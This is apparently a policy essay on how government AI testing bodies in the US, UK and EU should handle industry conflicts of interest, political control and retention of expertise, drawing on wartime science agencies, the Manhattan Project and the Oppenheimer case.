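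Cleared reviewers can give false assurance if officials choose friendly ones or forbid them to speak. Each reviewer should therefore have the right to publish one unclassified sentence on whether the public summary fairly describes the full results. Officials could check the sentence for secrets but could not change its verdict. If a reviewer judged a summary unfair, Congress or Parliament would know which report to ask for.

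## How can experts with ties to industry be kept impartial?

Most of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, many own shares in those companies, and some hope to go back. A testing body that turns all of them away will have too few people who can do the work, but if it ignores their ties, the public will have little reason to trust its results.

Ties to industry can bias an expert for or against a company. A tester with shares in OpenAI could gain from a report that delays an Anthropic model, and one who left a company after a quarrel may judge it too harshly. The hope of a future job is the hardest tie to deal with, because the expert has nothing to declare or sell.

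### Scientists and executives in wartime

OSRD's leaders had close ties to the institutions they paid. Karl Compton, a member of the NDRC, was president of MIT, and Vannevar Bush had been MIT's vice president and dean of engineering. Richard Tolman, another member, came from Caltech. Gross and Sampat report that the agency's two largest research divisions, which worked on radar and rockets, spent most of their money at MIT and Caltech respectively. Frank Jewett, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, was also president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.

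Several procedures limited conflicts of interest. The NDRC members who voted on proposals included Army and Navy representatives with no university to favour. In medicine, hundreds of outside researchers reviewed proposals and gave each one a letter grade. The government also kept the patents from the big university laboratories, so MIT could not profit from owning radar inventions.

These checks were better at stopping bad projects than at stopping favouritism between good institutions. The NDRC prioritised speed and quality over saving money or spreading it widely. Gross and Sampat also credit part of OSRD's success to trust among leaders who already knew one another, which probably made them slower to question a colleague's university. But MIT's radar worked, and soldiers would soon have noticed if it hadn't, whereas no one would find out as quickly that an AI test was too lenient.

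The dollar-a-year men, many of whom kept their company salaries, caused more controversy. In January 1942 a Senate committee on defence spending, led by Harry Truman, criticised the practice. It argued that an executive who drew a company salary and expected to return to the company would tend to see problems as the company did, even without meaning to. It did not accuse most of the men of dishonesty. The committee wanted the government to put them on its own payroll and have them cut ties with their companies. Donald Nelson, the head of war production, answered that many of the men he needed could not meet their family commitments on government pay. The committee still disliked the arrangement but let him keep it.

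Congress returned to the problem in 1962, when it rewrote the federal conflict-of-interest laws. The old laws, some of them from the Civil War era, treated a scientist who advised an agency for a few days much like a career official. The new law created the special government employee, who may keep an outside salary. It remained a crime for these employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances or their outside employer's, so an engineer on loan from Google can keep a Google salary but can't evaluate Google's models. Congress had therefore accepted both Nelson's point about pay and Truman's point about divided loyalty.

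### Kate Bingham and the Vaccine Taskforce

When Kate Bingham became chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, she was a managing partner at the investment firm SV Health Investors. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in her statement that a health department official examined all her activities in companies and funds before her appointment was final, and that the Cabinet Office signed off the result. She filled in a detailed declaration, updated it while in the post, and left several boards and committees. She calls the process "thorough and impressive", but she is not a neutral judge of it.

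Kate Bingham's appointment as chair of the UK's Vaccine Taskforce drew criticism. In July 2020, two months after she was appointed, her firm, SV Health Investors, announced a $65 million investment in one of its funds from British Patient Capital, which the government finances entirely. According to Pharmafile (2020), the government said she had "stepped away" from the firm, and Labour politicians wanted to know what this meant. The journalist Henry Goodwin pointed out that she was still a partner and had welcomed the new fund in a press release. The fund invested in Alchemab, a company she had been involved with. Her department replied that she had resigned from Alchemab before joining the taskforce and no longer had any knowledge of or influence over its operations.

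Bingham was also accused of cronyism. Fortune's *Kate Bingham* notes that her husband was a minister in Boris Johnson's government and that she was related by marriage to Johnson's sister. Fortune concludes that her experience as an investor proved invaluable.

The National Audit Office found that the government had worked "quickly and effectively" to secure access to vaccines. That finding is about results, and good results can't show that a conflict of interest was harmless. The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because an investment in her firm's fund does not show that she influenced any vaccine contract.

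The government could have settled much of this argument by publishing what it knew about its Covid advisers' interests. *The BMJ*, a medical journal, asked for lists of those interests, but officials refused some requests and did not answer others, according to *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*. Bingham may well have followed every rule, but the public had to take that on trust while her taskforce was spending public money.

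### Ian Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth had invested in several AI companies before he became chair of the taskforce that later became UK AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside the taskforce's scope.

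The terms of sale were unusually strict. He had to sell the shares at their value when he became chair in June 2023, regardless of their market price on the day of sale. An official who has six months to sell at the market price can still profit from a decision made in the fifth month. Fixing the price removed that incentive, but it could also be very expensive for the seller, because Anthropic's value has risen many times over since then.

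Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell companies within the institute's scope. He also agreed not to share inside information or take part in government purchases from companies in which he had an interest.

The public could not see these details for some time. A House of Lords committee asked about them in September 2023. Munby (2023), the department's most senior official, replied in October that she had reviewed his holdings in detail but that their joint statement was commercially sensitive. The department later described the main terms in a register without obvious harm, so it could have done so in 2023.

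### When recusal was not enough

Matt Clifford, another technology investor, helped to set up the same taskforce and later advised the prime minister on AI. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out his terms as adviser. He could not make new AI investments and needed written permission to change the size of his existing holdings. For ten weeks after the job ended, he had to stay out of all investment decisions at his own firm.

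The harder test came in September 2026, when Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research and pays for a licence to use Anthropic's products. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had approved the arrangement, on condition that he take no part in matters where a conflict of interest could arise. Members of Parliament objected, though nobody alleged that he had done anything improper, and five days after joining Anthropic he announced that he would leave ARIA.

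Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether any conflict of interest was too significant for recusal to manage. A reasonable answer is that it depends on how much of the job the person can still do after recusal. An engineer who steps aside from one company's models can still test other companies' models. But the chair of a public body is responsible for everything it does, and if he also works for one of its suppliers, people will doubt even decisions he took no part in.

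Like Clifford, former prime minister Rishi Sunak has moved to industry, taking roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argues that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can later weaken the government's bargaining position. A rule that covers only what officials own on their first day does not address this problem.

### The removal of Collin Burns

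In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He lasted about four days, and accounts of what happened differ.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring paperwork when the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. It also reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. But MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, says Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out over his ties to the company, which had clashed with the administration.

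Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a person can start work before the paperwork is complete, but the disagreement about motive matters more. Only the press version gives a reason for the change. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the secretary of war had declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary for the specific justification. The press version seems more likely, but it relies on a few news reports that others have repeated.

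Neither version includes a specific conflict of interest, such as shares that Burns had refused to sell. One reasonable objection to him was that Anthropic is one of the main companies CAISI tests, so a director who had to step aside from its models would have missed much of the work. If that was the concern, officials should have raised it before they chose him. An employer's dispute with the government is a different problem, which an expert can't resolve by selling shares. Other company researchers may now wonder whether they could leave a good job and lose the new one within a week.

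### Why short-term recruits stay away

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares or options, which usually vest (become the employee's property) in stages over several years. Employees who leave early lose whatever hasn't vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Few people will give up that much money to be independent, especially for a temporary job.

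The Institute for Law & AI found that this makes selling especially unappealing to people who would serve only briefly. Its researchers also warn that limits on what people may do after government service could interfere with their careers long after a short appointment ends.

Those limits are narrower than many recruits may fear. Under the 1962 law and its later amendments, former officials can generally take a job at a company whose model they tested. The main permanent ban is on representing the company before the government in the same matter. This matters little to an engineer who writes code, but it seriously restricts someone whose next job involves negotiating with regulators. An agency should explain this difference in its first conversation with a candidate.

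### What each remedy does

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses | Cost in recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment (selling the shares) | Profit from a company's success or a rival's failure | Friendships and the hope of a job | High when one company's shares are most of a person's wealth |
| Blind trust | Trading on inside information | Officials' knowledge of what they put in | Moderate |
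| Recusal | Decisions about one's own company | Informal influence on colleagues | Low, but the body loses some of the person's most useful work |
| Waiver | Nothing, since it permits the conflict | The whole conflict | None |
| Waiting period | Use of fresh secrets, and jobs as a quick reward | Knowledge that stays valuable for years | High if nobody pays the person meanwhile |
| Mixed team | One person's bias settling the result | Assumptions that the whole team shares | None, but each test needs more people |

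Divestment is the cleanest way to remove a financial conflict of interest. Under American tax law, regular officials who have to sell assets can often postpone the tax on their gains if they put the money into approved investments such as diversified funds. Special government employees, who serve for the shortest time, don't qualify. Congress could extend the benefit to them at little cost.

In a blind trust, an independent manager buys and sells a person's investments without telling the owner. This suits a politician with a mixed portfolio but does little for a researcher whose wealth is in one AI company, because she knows what she put in. If the shares don't trade on a public market, the manager may be unable to sell them for years.

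Recusal requires few resources, but it can quickly leave a small team short of staff. If a testing body has three people who can run its hardest cyber tests and two of them used to work at OpenAI, one person must do the work of three whenever OpenAI sends a new model. A testing body that relies on recusal should therefore avoid hiring most of its specialists in one field from the same company.

Under American law, an agency can normally waive a conflict of interest only if the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work, which rules out a large holding in a company the person is testing. For members of formal advisory committees, the agency can also weigh the need for their expertise against the conflict. That is reasonable for a scientist who gives advice as part of a group, but much less so for someone who judges a company's test results.

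The waiting period before a departing researcher can take a job in industry should depend on how long the information she holds must stay secret. Ten weeks, the period in Clifford's terms, is long enough for an unreleased model's release date to become public, but too short to protect a test that the government plans to use for the next two years. A longer ban would protect the test but might leave the researcher with no employer in her own field, so a government that wants a six-month ban should be willing to pay her for those months.

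Experts who sell their shares in a company may still have friends there and share its habits of thought, and only teams that mix people from different backgrounds do much to counter this. According to the UK government, the Vaccine Taskforce had a steering group of outside experts and senior civil servants. A testing body could ask a former Anthropic researcher to suggest ways to attack an Anthropic model, but leave the choice of final tests and the writing of the conclusions to colleagues from a university and a rival company.

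Every remedy works better if outsiders can see it. Sovereign AI, another British government AI body, provides a useful model in its *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman*. The document explains who interviewed Ashman, that ministers played no part in choosing her, and that she is recused from decisions that affect her own interests. A short page like this would have answered many of the questions about Bingham and Hogarth.

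### A researcher who can spare six months

An imaginary researcher at an American AI company wants to help CAISI for six months. Two years ago she received shares worth $1 million, vesting evenly over four years. Their price has since tripled, so the vested and unvested halves are now worth $1.5 million each. She also earns $250,000 a year in cash. Six months of full-time work is 26 five-day weeks, or 130 days, which is exactly the limit for a special government employee.

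If she stays at the company for the next two years, she will receive $500,000 in cash and $1.5 million in shares. The table compares this, before tax and at today's share price, with three ways of joining the government. In the options where the government pays her, she earns the General Schedule ceiling of $197,200 a year, or $98,600 for the six months.

| Arrangement | Income over two years | Cost to her | Main conflict left |
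|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on full company pay | $2 million | Nothing | The company pays her $500,000 in cash and shares while she works for the government |
| Unpaid leave, with vesting paused | About $1.6 million | About $400,000, most of it shares that arrive six months late | She owns shares and will return to the company |
| Resignation and sale of her shares, then a similar job elsewhere | About $850,000 | About $1.15 million | Old loyalties and the search for a new job |

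The last row assumes that her next employer gives her another $1 million of shares over four years. She loses so much because the new shares come at today's price, while the old ones had tripled in value. She would also have to sell the $1.5 million of shares she already owns, pay tax on the gain, and miss any further rise in their price.

Even then, she might not be free to test her old employer's models. Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from matters involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. Her whole appointment would fall within that year. The company also couldn't easily solve the problem by giving her the unvested shares when she leaves, because a special payment of more than $10,000 to someone about to join the government can trigger a two-year ban on matters involving the company.

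Resigning for six months is therefore a poor choice for both her and the government. Unpaid leave is better, as long as CAISSI gives her work that her shares cannot bias. She should not work on her employer's models, and probably not on its closest rivals' either, because a bad result for a rival could raise the value of her shares. She could still build a cyber range, improve the testing software, or teach permanent staff how to spot a model that cheats. If her company's model caused an incident, investigators could question her as a witness without letting her judge the evidence.

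Selling is more worthwhile for a longer appointment. Someone who joins for three years and sells all their holdings can work on every company's models in the last two years, and Hogarth's pricing rule would remove any temptation to delay the sale. CAISSI should settle the terms in writing, including any authorisation to work on a former employer's models, before it asks anyone to resign.

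## Who directs the experts, and who checks them?

An expert who has sold her shares no longer depends on a company, but she still takes orders from officials. If political control is too weak, unelected experts settle questions that belong to voters and their representatives, but if it is too strong, politicians can bend experts' findings to suit a policy, a party or a favoured company.

Solving one of these problems can easily make the other worse. If no minister can dismiss a director, it is hard to bully the director but also hard to correct their mistakes. It helps to have testers measure how much of a simulated attack a model can complete, and ministers decide whether that is dangerous enough to delay a product that millions of people want. This separation is imperfect because testers choose which attacks to simulate, but it gives a fair way to judge the arrangements governments have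 tried.

### How Roosevelt controlled OSRD

*Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) placed the Office of Scientific Research and Development in the Executive Office of the President. Its director, Vannevar Bush, worked "under the direction and supervision of the President" and needed Roosevelt's approval to create a main division or appoint its head.

The Army and the Navy also had a say. Each named an officer to the NDRC, whose members voted on what to recommend to Bush. James Conant had replaced Bush as the committee's chairman in 1941, so Bush no longer presided over votes he could overrule. Under the order, the committee's research was to supplement the services' own work, and the services decided whether to use what OSRD developed.

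In 1941, Congress gained the power to refuse funding. Roosevelt had paid for the original NDRC out of his discretionary budget, but OSRD depended on congressional appropriations.

Within these limits Bush had a lot of power, most of which came from the president. He reported directly to Roosevelt and could invoke the prestige of the White House when he dealt with other agencies, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Several groups wanted to run wartime medical research, and Gross and Sampat report that Bush agreed to take it on only after he was assured that Roosevelt would back him in any fight between agencies.

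This arrangement kept the experts under control and gave them influence, but it depended heavily on Roosevelt's support. He had created OSRD by executive order, so he or a successor could have abolished it the same way.

### How the Manhattan Project avoided Congress

Most of these checks did not apply to the atomic bomb project. In late 1941, on Roosevelt's instructions, Bush took all uranium work away from the NDRC, according to OSTI. That committee, which included Army and Navy members, therefore stopped reviewing the work. Broad policy passed to a group of five: Bush, Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Vice President Henry Wallace, the only elected official among them.

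Officials hid the project's money in the War Department's budget, as Patterson (1945) explained to Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. Some of the money came from funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and some from a budget line called "Expediting Production". When the department needed more, its leaders told a House subcommittee in secret session that the project required large sums, but described it only in general terms.

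By 1944 the administration feared that Germany was ahead and wanted money specifically for the bomb. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, explains how the administration got $800 million while only seven or eight legislators knew. Stimson and Bush briefed House leaders and brought Marshall along because members admired him. One senator was invited to a later meeting by phone an hour beforehand and told not to tell even his staff where he was going. The officials asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions. Edmondson searched the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about the money.

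A few members did get suspicious. Harry Truman's Senate committee, which had criticised the dollar-a-year men, decided to visit the plutonium works near Pasco in Washington State, but the War Department refused. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. When Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Truman became president, Stimson had to tell him after all. Truman now had the final say over a weapon that other officials had been discussing for years, and he had less than four months to learn about it before the United States dropped the first bomb on Japan.

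Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more persistent. He served on a House subcommittee that approved military spending, and he paid for his own trips to look for waste at Army sites. In a 1965 interview in the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves remembered advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman away from the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

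By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, and Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson, who supervised part of the funding as under secretary of war, met Engel and two colleagues. He reproached Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer, and told the three men that he did not know the project's nature himself. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while. He also suggested that two senators and two congressmen tour the main sites.

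Engel and a handful of colleagues eventually saw Oak Ridge. Groves wrote that they were impressed enough to ask whether the site needed more money, but Edmondson told Statecraft that she is skeptical of some of his claims.

The War Department had good reason to keep the bomb secret from Germany, and a congressman who leaked it could have done great harm. But Soviet intelligence still knew more about Los Alamos than nearly all of Congress did. The few members who saw any accounts could check only whether the roads cost too much, and could not ask whether the country still needed the bomb once Germany was close to defeat.

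An AI testing body has no comparable excuse. It costs tens of millions of dollars, which a government can put openly in its budget, and most of what it tests is on sale or soon will be. The precedent is still useful because it shows that a few properly briefed legislators can keep a secret. Legislators who oversee an AI testing body should also be free to ask questions and refuse the money.

### The fight over atomic energy, 1945–46

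Scientists inside the project had as little success as Engel. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, but Groves delayed it and Truman never saw it. After the war many of these scientists took their arguments to Congress and the newspapers instead.

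In October 1945 two members of Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee planned a single day of hearings. Bush, Conant and, at first, Oppenheimer supported the bill, but many younger scientists feared that the Army would control their research permanently. Truman's budget officials objected that the president would have too little control over the commission.

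Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had already formed local associations. In November these groups set up a national federation, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Its members explained nuclear physics to senators, gave talks and wrote for the press. In December a new senator, Brien McMahon, offered them an alternative, a bill for a full-time, all-civilian commission.

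Supporters of civilian control almost lost the argument in February 1946, when news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the case for military control. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board wide powers to review the commission's work. After many people wrote letters of protest, he accepted a weaker version, in which a committee of officers could advise the commission and appeal to the president but could not overrule the civilians.

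Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A committee of scientists advised them. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives had a right to be kept "fully and currently informed". In 1944, only seven or eight legislators had known about the bomb project's funding.

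The scientists had influenced the law by persuading elected politicians in public, which is a legitimate way for experts to use their knowledge. They did not all agree, and they did not get everything they wanted, since the act's secrecy rules were at least as harsh as those they had feared.

### Two ways of punishing advice

Oppenheimer was the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission's committee of scientific advisers. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the committee met on 28–30 October, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission. The committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. President Truman overruled it in January 1950, as he was entitled to do.

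Nearly four years later William Borden, until recently the joint committee's chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his Communist associations, which officials knew about when Groves cleared him in 1943 and when the commission cleared him in 1947. But the list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

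A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance to read. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission then voted four to one against him, a day before his clearance was due to expire. Its majority said it based the decision on his associations and his lack of candour, including the false story he had told Army investigators about his friend Haakon Chevalier, and not on his advice.

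Bush warned the board that people could see the charges as putting a man on trial for his opinions. Other advisers had reason to fear that advice a president rejected might count against them years later, under a different president. Scientists kept advising the government, and in 1957 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had testified for Oppenheimer, helped persuade President Dwight Eisenhower to appoint a science adviser. But how much candour the government lost is hard to measure, because advisers who decided to keep quiet left no record. In 2022 the energy secretary vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

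Eisenhower's new adviser chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave presidents confidential advice on weapons, space and research. During Richard Nixon's presidency, some current and former members publicly opposed his policies. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, testified to Congress in 1970 against the supersonic airliner the administration was funding. He had led a panel that wrote a report criticizing the aircraft. The White House withheld the report until it lost a lawsuit.

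In January 1973, soon after his re-election, Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office that supported it. He presented this as a staff cut, but many scientists saw it as revenge. Both motives may have played a part.

Nixon's complaint was reasonable, because a president will not ask for frank private advice if he expects the adviser to campaign against him. But closing the forum in which advisers had spoken left nobody in the White House whose job was to tell him that a technical project was a mistake. The decision against Oppenheimer had already given individual advisers a reason to be cautious.

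Congress created a White House science office in 1976, and later presidents appointed new committees of outside advisers. President Trump has asked the current committee for a report on AI risks, according to ABC News. David Sacks left his job as Trump's AI adviser to join the committee earlier this year, as reported in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks may give good advice, but he will be helping to assess risks he was recently responsible for managing.

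### Who directs CAISSI now?

Until 2026 the director of the American testing centre answered to the head of NIST, who answered to the commerce secretary. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, describes how that changed. Around April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

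In November the Associated Press reported, in a story published by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

It also had no permanent head. When Chris Fall resigned as director in July, a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. By early November it had not named one.

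Trump added another layer on 4 October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton is to coordinate AI policy across the government. Axios had reported in June that Cairncross and Bessent had clashed. A tester at the centre could therefore receive conflicting instructions from Commerce, the White House and the Force, and Congress would struggle to find out who had given which order.

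Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

Nobody has shown that an official changed a test result. The critics' evidence is indirect and includes the halt to publication and the removal of Collin Burns after four days. Khanna adds that the centre has reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president's AI Action Plan told it to study this and publish where appropriate. Withholding those findings would not help American companies, which weakens the theory that the industry is behind all of these changes. But if the reports are accurate, somebody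 has still removed an awkward subject from the centre's public work.

American intelligence agencies have had a more open dispute of this kind. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was not coordinating the operations of a criminal gang, which undercut the White House's legal reasoning. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, later fired the council's acting chair and vice chair. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence, and Democrats accused her of the same, according to The Washington Times (2026). Conservatives make a similar complaint about a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Outsiders cannot easily settle such arguments, because the evidence is secret and each side accuses the other of politicising intelligence.

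The opposing view is that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. A White House official also told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had made the move necessary. Events earlier in 2026 support this argument. The administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company had to take it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick.

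Independence does testers little good if nobody consults them, and Bush would have understood the wish to move closer to decision-makers. But the armed services could check his results by putting them to use. Outsiders cannot check the centre's tests this way, especially when officials classify the results.

The informality is more worrying than the closeness. If the White House wants to direct the centre, it should publish an order stating what it controls. It could reasonably choose which dangers the centre studies first and how soon the centre must report. It should have no power to change a score, a method or the testers' written conclusion. The move had brought the centre no extra money by November, though a few weeks is too short to judge.

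### Control in London and Brussels

UK AISI, which sits inside a ministry, also has links to other powerful parts of government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. According to Transformer, such links help explain why the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

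| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs it | Commerce Department formally; White House officials informally | The science secretary | The European Commission |
| What fixes its tasks | Administration policy | Ministerial policy | The EU AI Act |
| Which legislature can question it | Congress | Parliament | European Parliament |
| Who can review its decisions | It makes no binding ones | It makes no binding ones | EU courts |

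Britain's main advantage is a clear line of responsibility. One minister answers to Parliament for the institute, and a Commons committee can question the minister and the staff. The staff are civil servants, whose code forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. If a superior tells them to break the code, they can complain to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers.

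These protections have limits. Civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak for their minister. The institute also has no founding law, so a minister can change its purpose without a vote. When the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025, he also announced a stronger focus on crime and national security. Ministers have so far let the institute publish damaging findings, but a future minister could tell it to stop just as easily.

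The EU AI Office has the firmest legal footing and the most power that it could abuse. The Commission cannot drop its duties without a change in the law, and a fined company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The independent scientific panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder for officials to claim later that they did not know.

But the office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. The commissioners who approve a fine on an American AI company may be trying to avoid American tariffs in the same month. Parliament can question them and dismiss the whole Commission with a two-thirds majority, but that is too drastic a response to one badly handled investigation. The Commission could reduce suspicion that trade concerns influenced a penalty by publishing the office's technical findings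 separately from the penalty decision. Readers could then see whether the commissioners had disagreed with the evidence or decided to be lenient.

### Which safeguards would help?

The easiest protection to set up needs no new law. Before a test begins, the staff write down the method, the pass mark and what they will conclude from each range of scores, and they lodge a dated copy with an outside body. An official who wants a gentler conclusion must then argue openly against a standard set before anyone knew the result. Testers still need to correct faulty tests, as UK AISI's experience shows, but they can record each change and the reason for it.

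A founding statute gives more lasting protection, and Congress is considering bills that would give CAISSI one. Abolishing the centre would then require another law. A statute protects the centre's staff less. According to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026), in April 2026 Trump reportedly fired every member of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, although the law requires the board to exist. Its members had fixed six-year terms.

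A fixed term for the director therefore needs a limit on dismissal, like the one that protected the atomic energy commissioners. The Trump administration disputes how far Congress may restrict the president's power to dismiss officials. A more modest rule would require whoever dismisses the director to send Congress written reasons. Under such a rule, the public might have had an official explanation for Burns's removal instead of competing newspaper accounts.

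The government could still get rid of a protected director by withdrawing their security clearance. Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and in April 2025 Trump revoked that of Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cyber defence agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review the substance of such decisions. Congress could create a small panel of judges with clearances to hear appeals from senior testers, and bar officials from using people's technical advice as evidence against them.

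Legislators can also ask for regular reports. So far, Budd (2026), a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, have had to write letters. Khanna asked Commerce to reply by 1 September, but a member of the minority party cannot force a department to answer. A law modelled on the 1946 act would require the department to inform a committee, so legislators would not have to rely on its goodwill. The centre should send its full classified findings to the committee and the White House on the same day, so that nobody has time to edit either copy.

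The atomic precedent also shows that legislators can misuse oversight. In the summer of 1949, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper used the joint committee to accuse the commission of gross mismanagement, but the committee's majority did not support him. Borden had learned about Oppenheimer's file while working for the same committee. A committee on AI testing should have equal numbers from both parties and ask about methods and results, leaving staff members' private lives to the security officers.

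An inspector with a security clearance could investigate a committee's suspicions. Unlike a reviewer who reads a finished report, an inspector can demand earlier drafts and emails, interview staff and find out who removed a paragraph. American departments already have inspectors general for this kind of work, but Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector for AI testing would be safer in an agency that belongs to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, because the president cannot dismiss its staff.

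All of these people depend on somebody inside the testing body to tell them when something is wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, has a procedure that a testing body could copy. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a written objection, a panel not involved in the decision reviews it, and the employee can ask the commission to publish the result. For AI tests, the objection should go to every official who receives the report, without passing through the director's office, so that it doesn't stop with the people it challenges, as Szilard's petition did.

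## How can the expertise outlast the emergency?

Most people who join a government in an emergency plan to help for a while and then leave. OSRD, the American wartime research agency, closed on 31 December 1947, and nearly all its scientists had left long before. Several recent bodies ended faster and with less planning. The British and American AI institutes have both already lost senior people.

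### After the Second World War

Vannevar Bush, OSRD's director, wanted it to close and began planning the closure in 1944. He found other agencies to continue parts of its work. The Public Health Service took over dozens of medical contracts, which grew into the research grants that the National Institutes of Health still gives universities. In August 1946 the Navy opened the Office of Naval Research, which paid for a great deal of university science.

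Other parts of the handover went badly. In 1945 the National Academy of Sciences set up a board to keep civilian scientists working on weapons, but the White House blocked its funding and it soon closed. That July, Bush proposed a permanent civilian foundation in his report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In 1947 President Truman vetoed the first bill to create one, because a part-time board would have chosen its director. The National Science Foundation did not exist until 1950, and it lacked the defence division Bush had wanted.

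MIT's radar laboratory closed at the end of 1945, but some of its staff stayed on for six months or more to write down what they had learned. Their 28-volume series taught radar to a generation of engineers who had never worked there.

Los Alamos had no such plan. Its staff fell from more than 3,000 to about 1,000 after Japan surrendered, as professors returned to their universities and students to their degrees. Oppenheimer left in October 1945. His successor, the physicist Norris Bradbury, agreed to stay for six months. Nobody could tell him whether the laboratory had a future, because Congress spent the next year arguing over who should control atomic energy. Edward Teller, one of the leading theorists, left when Bradbury could not promise him a big enough programme.

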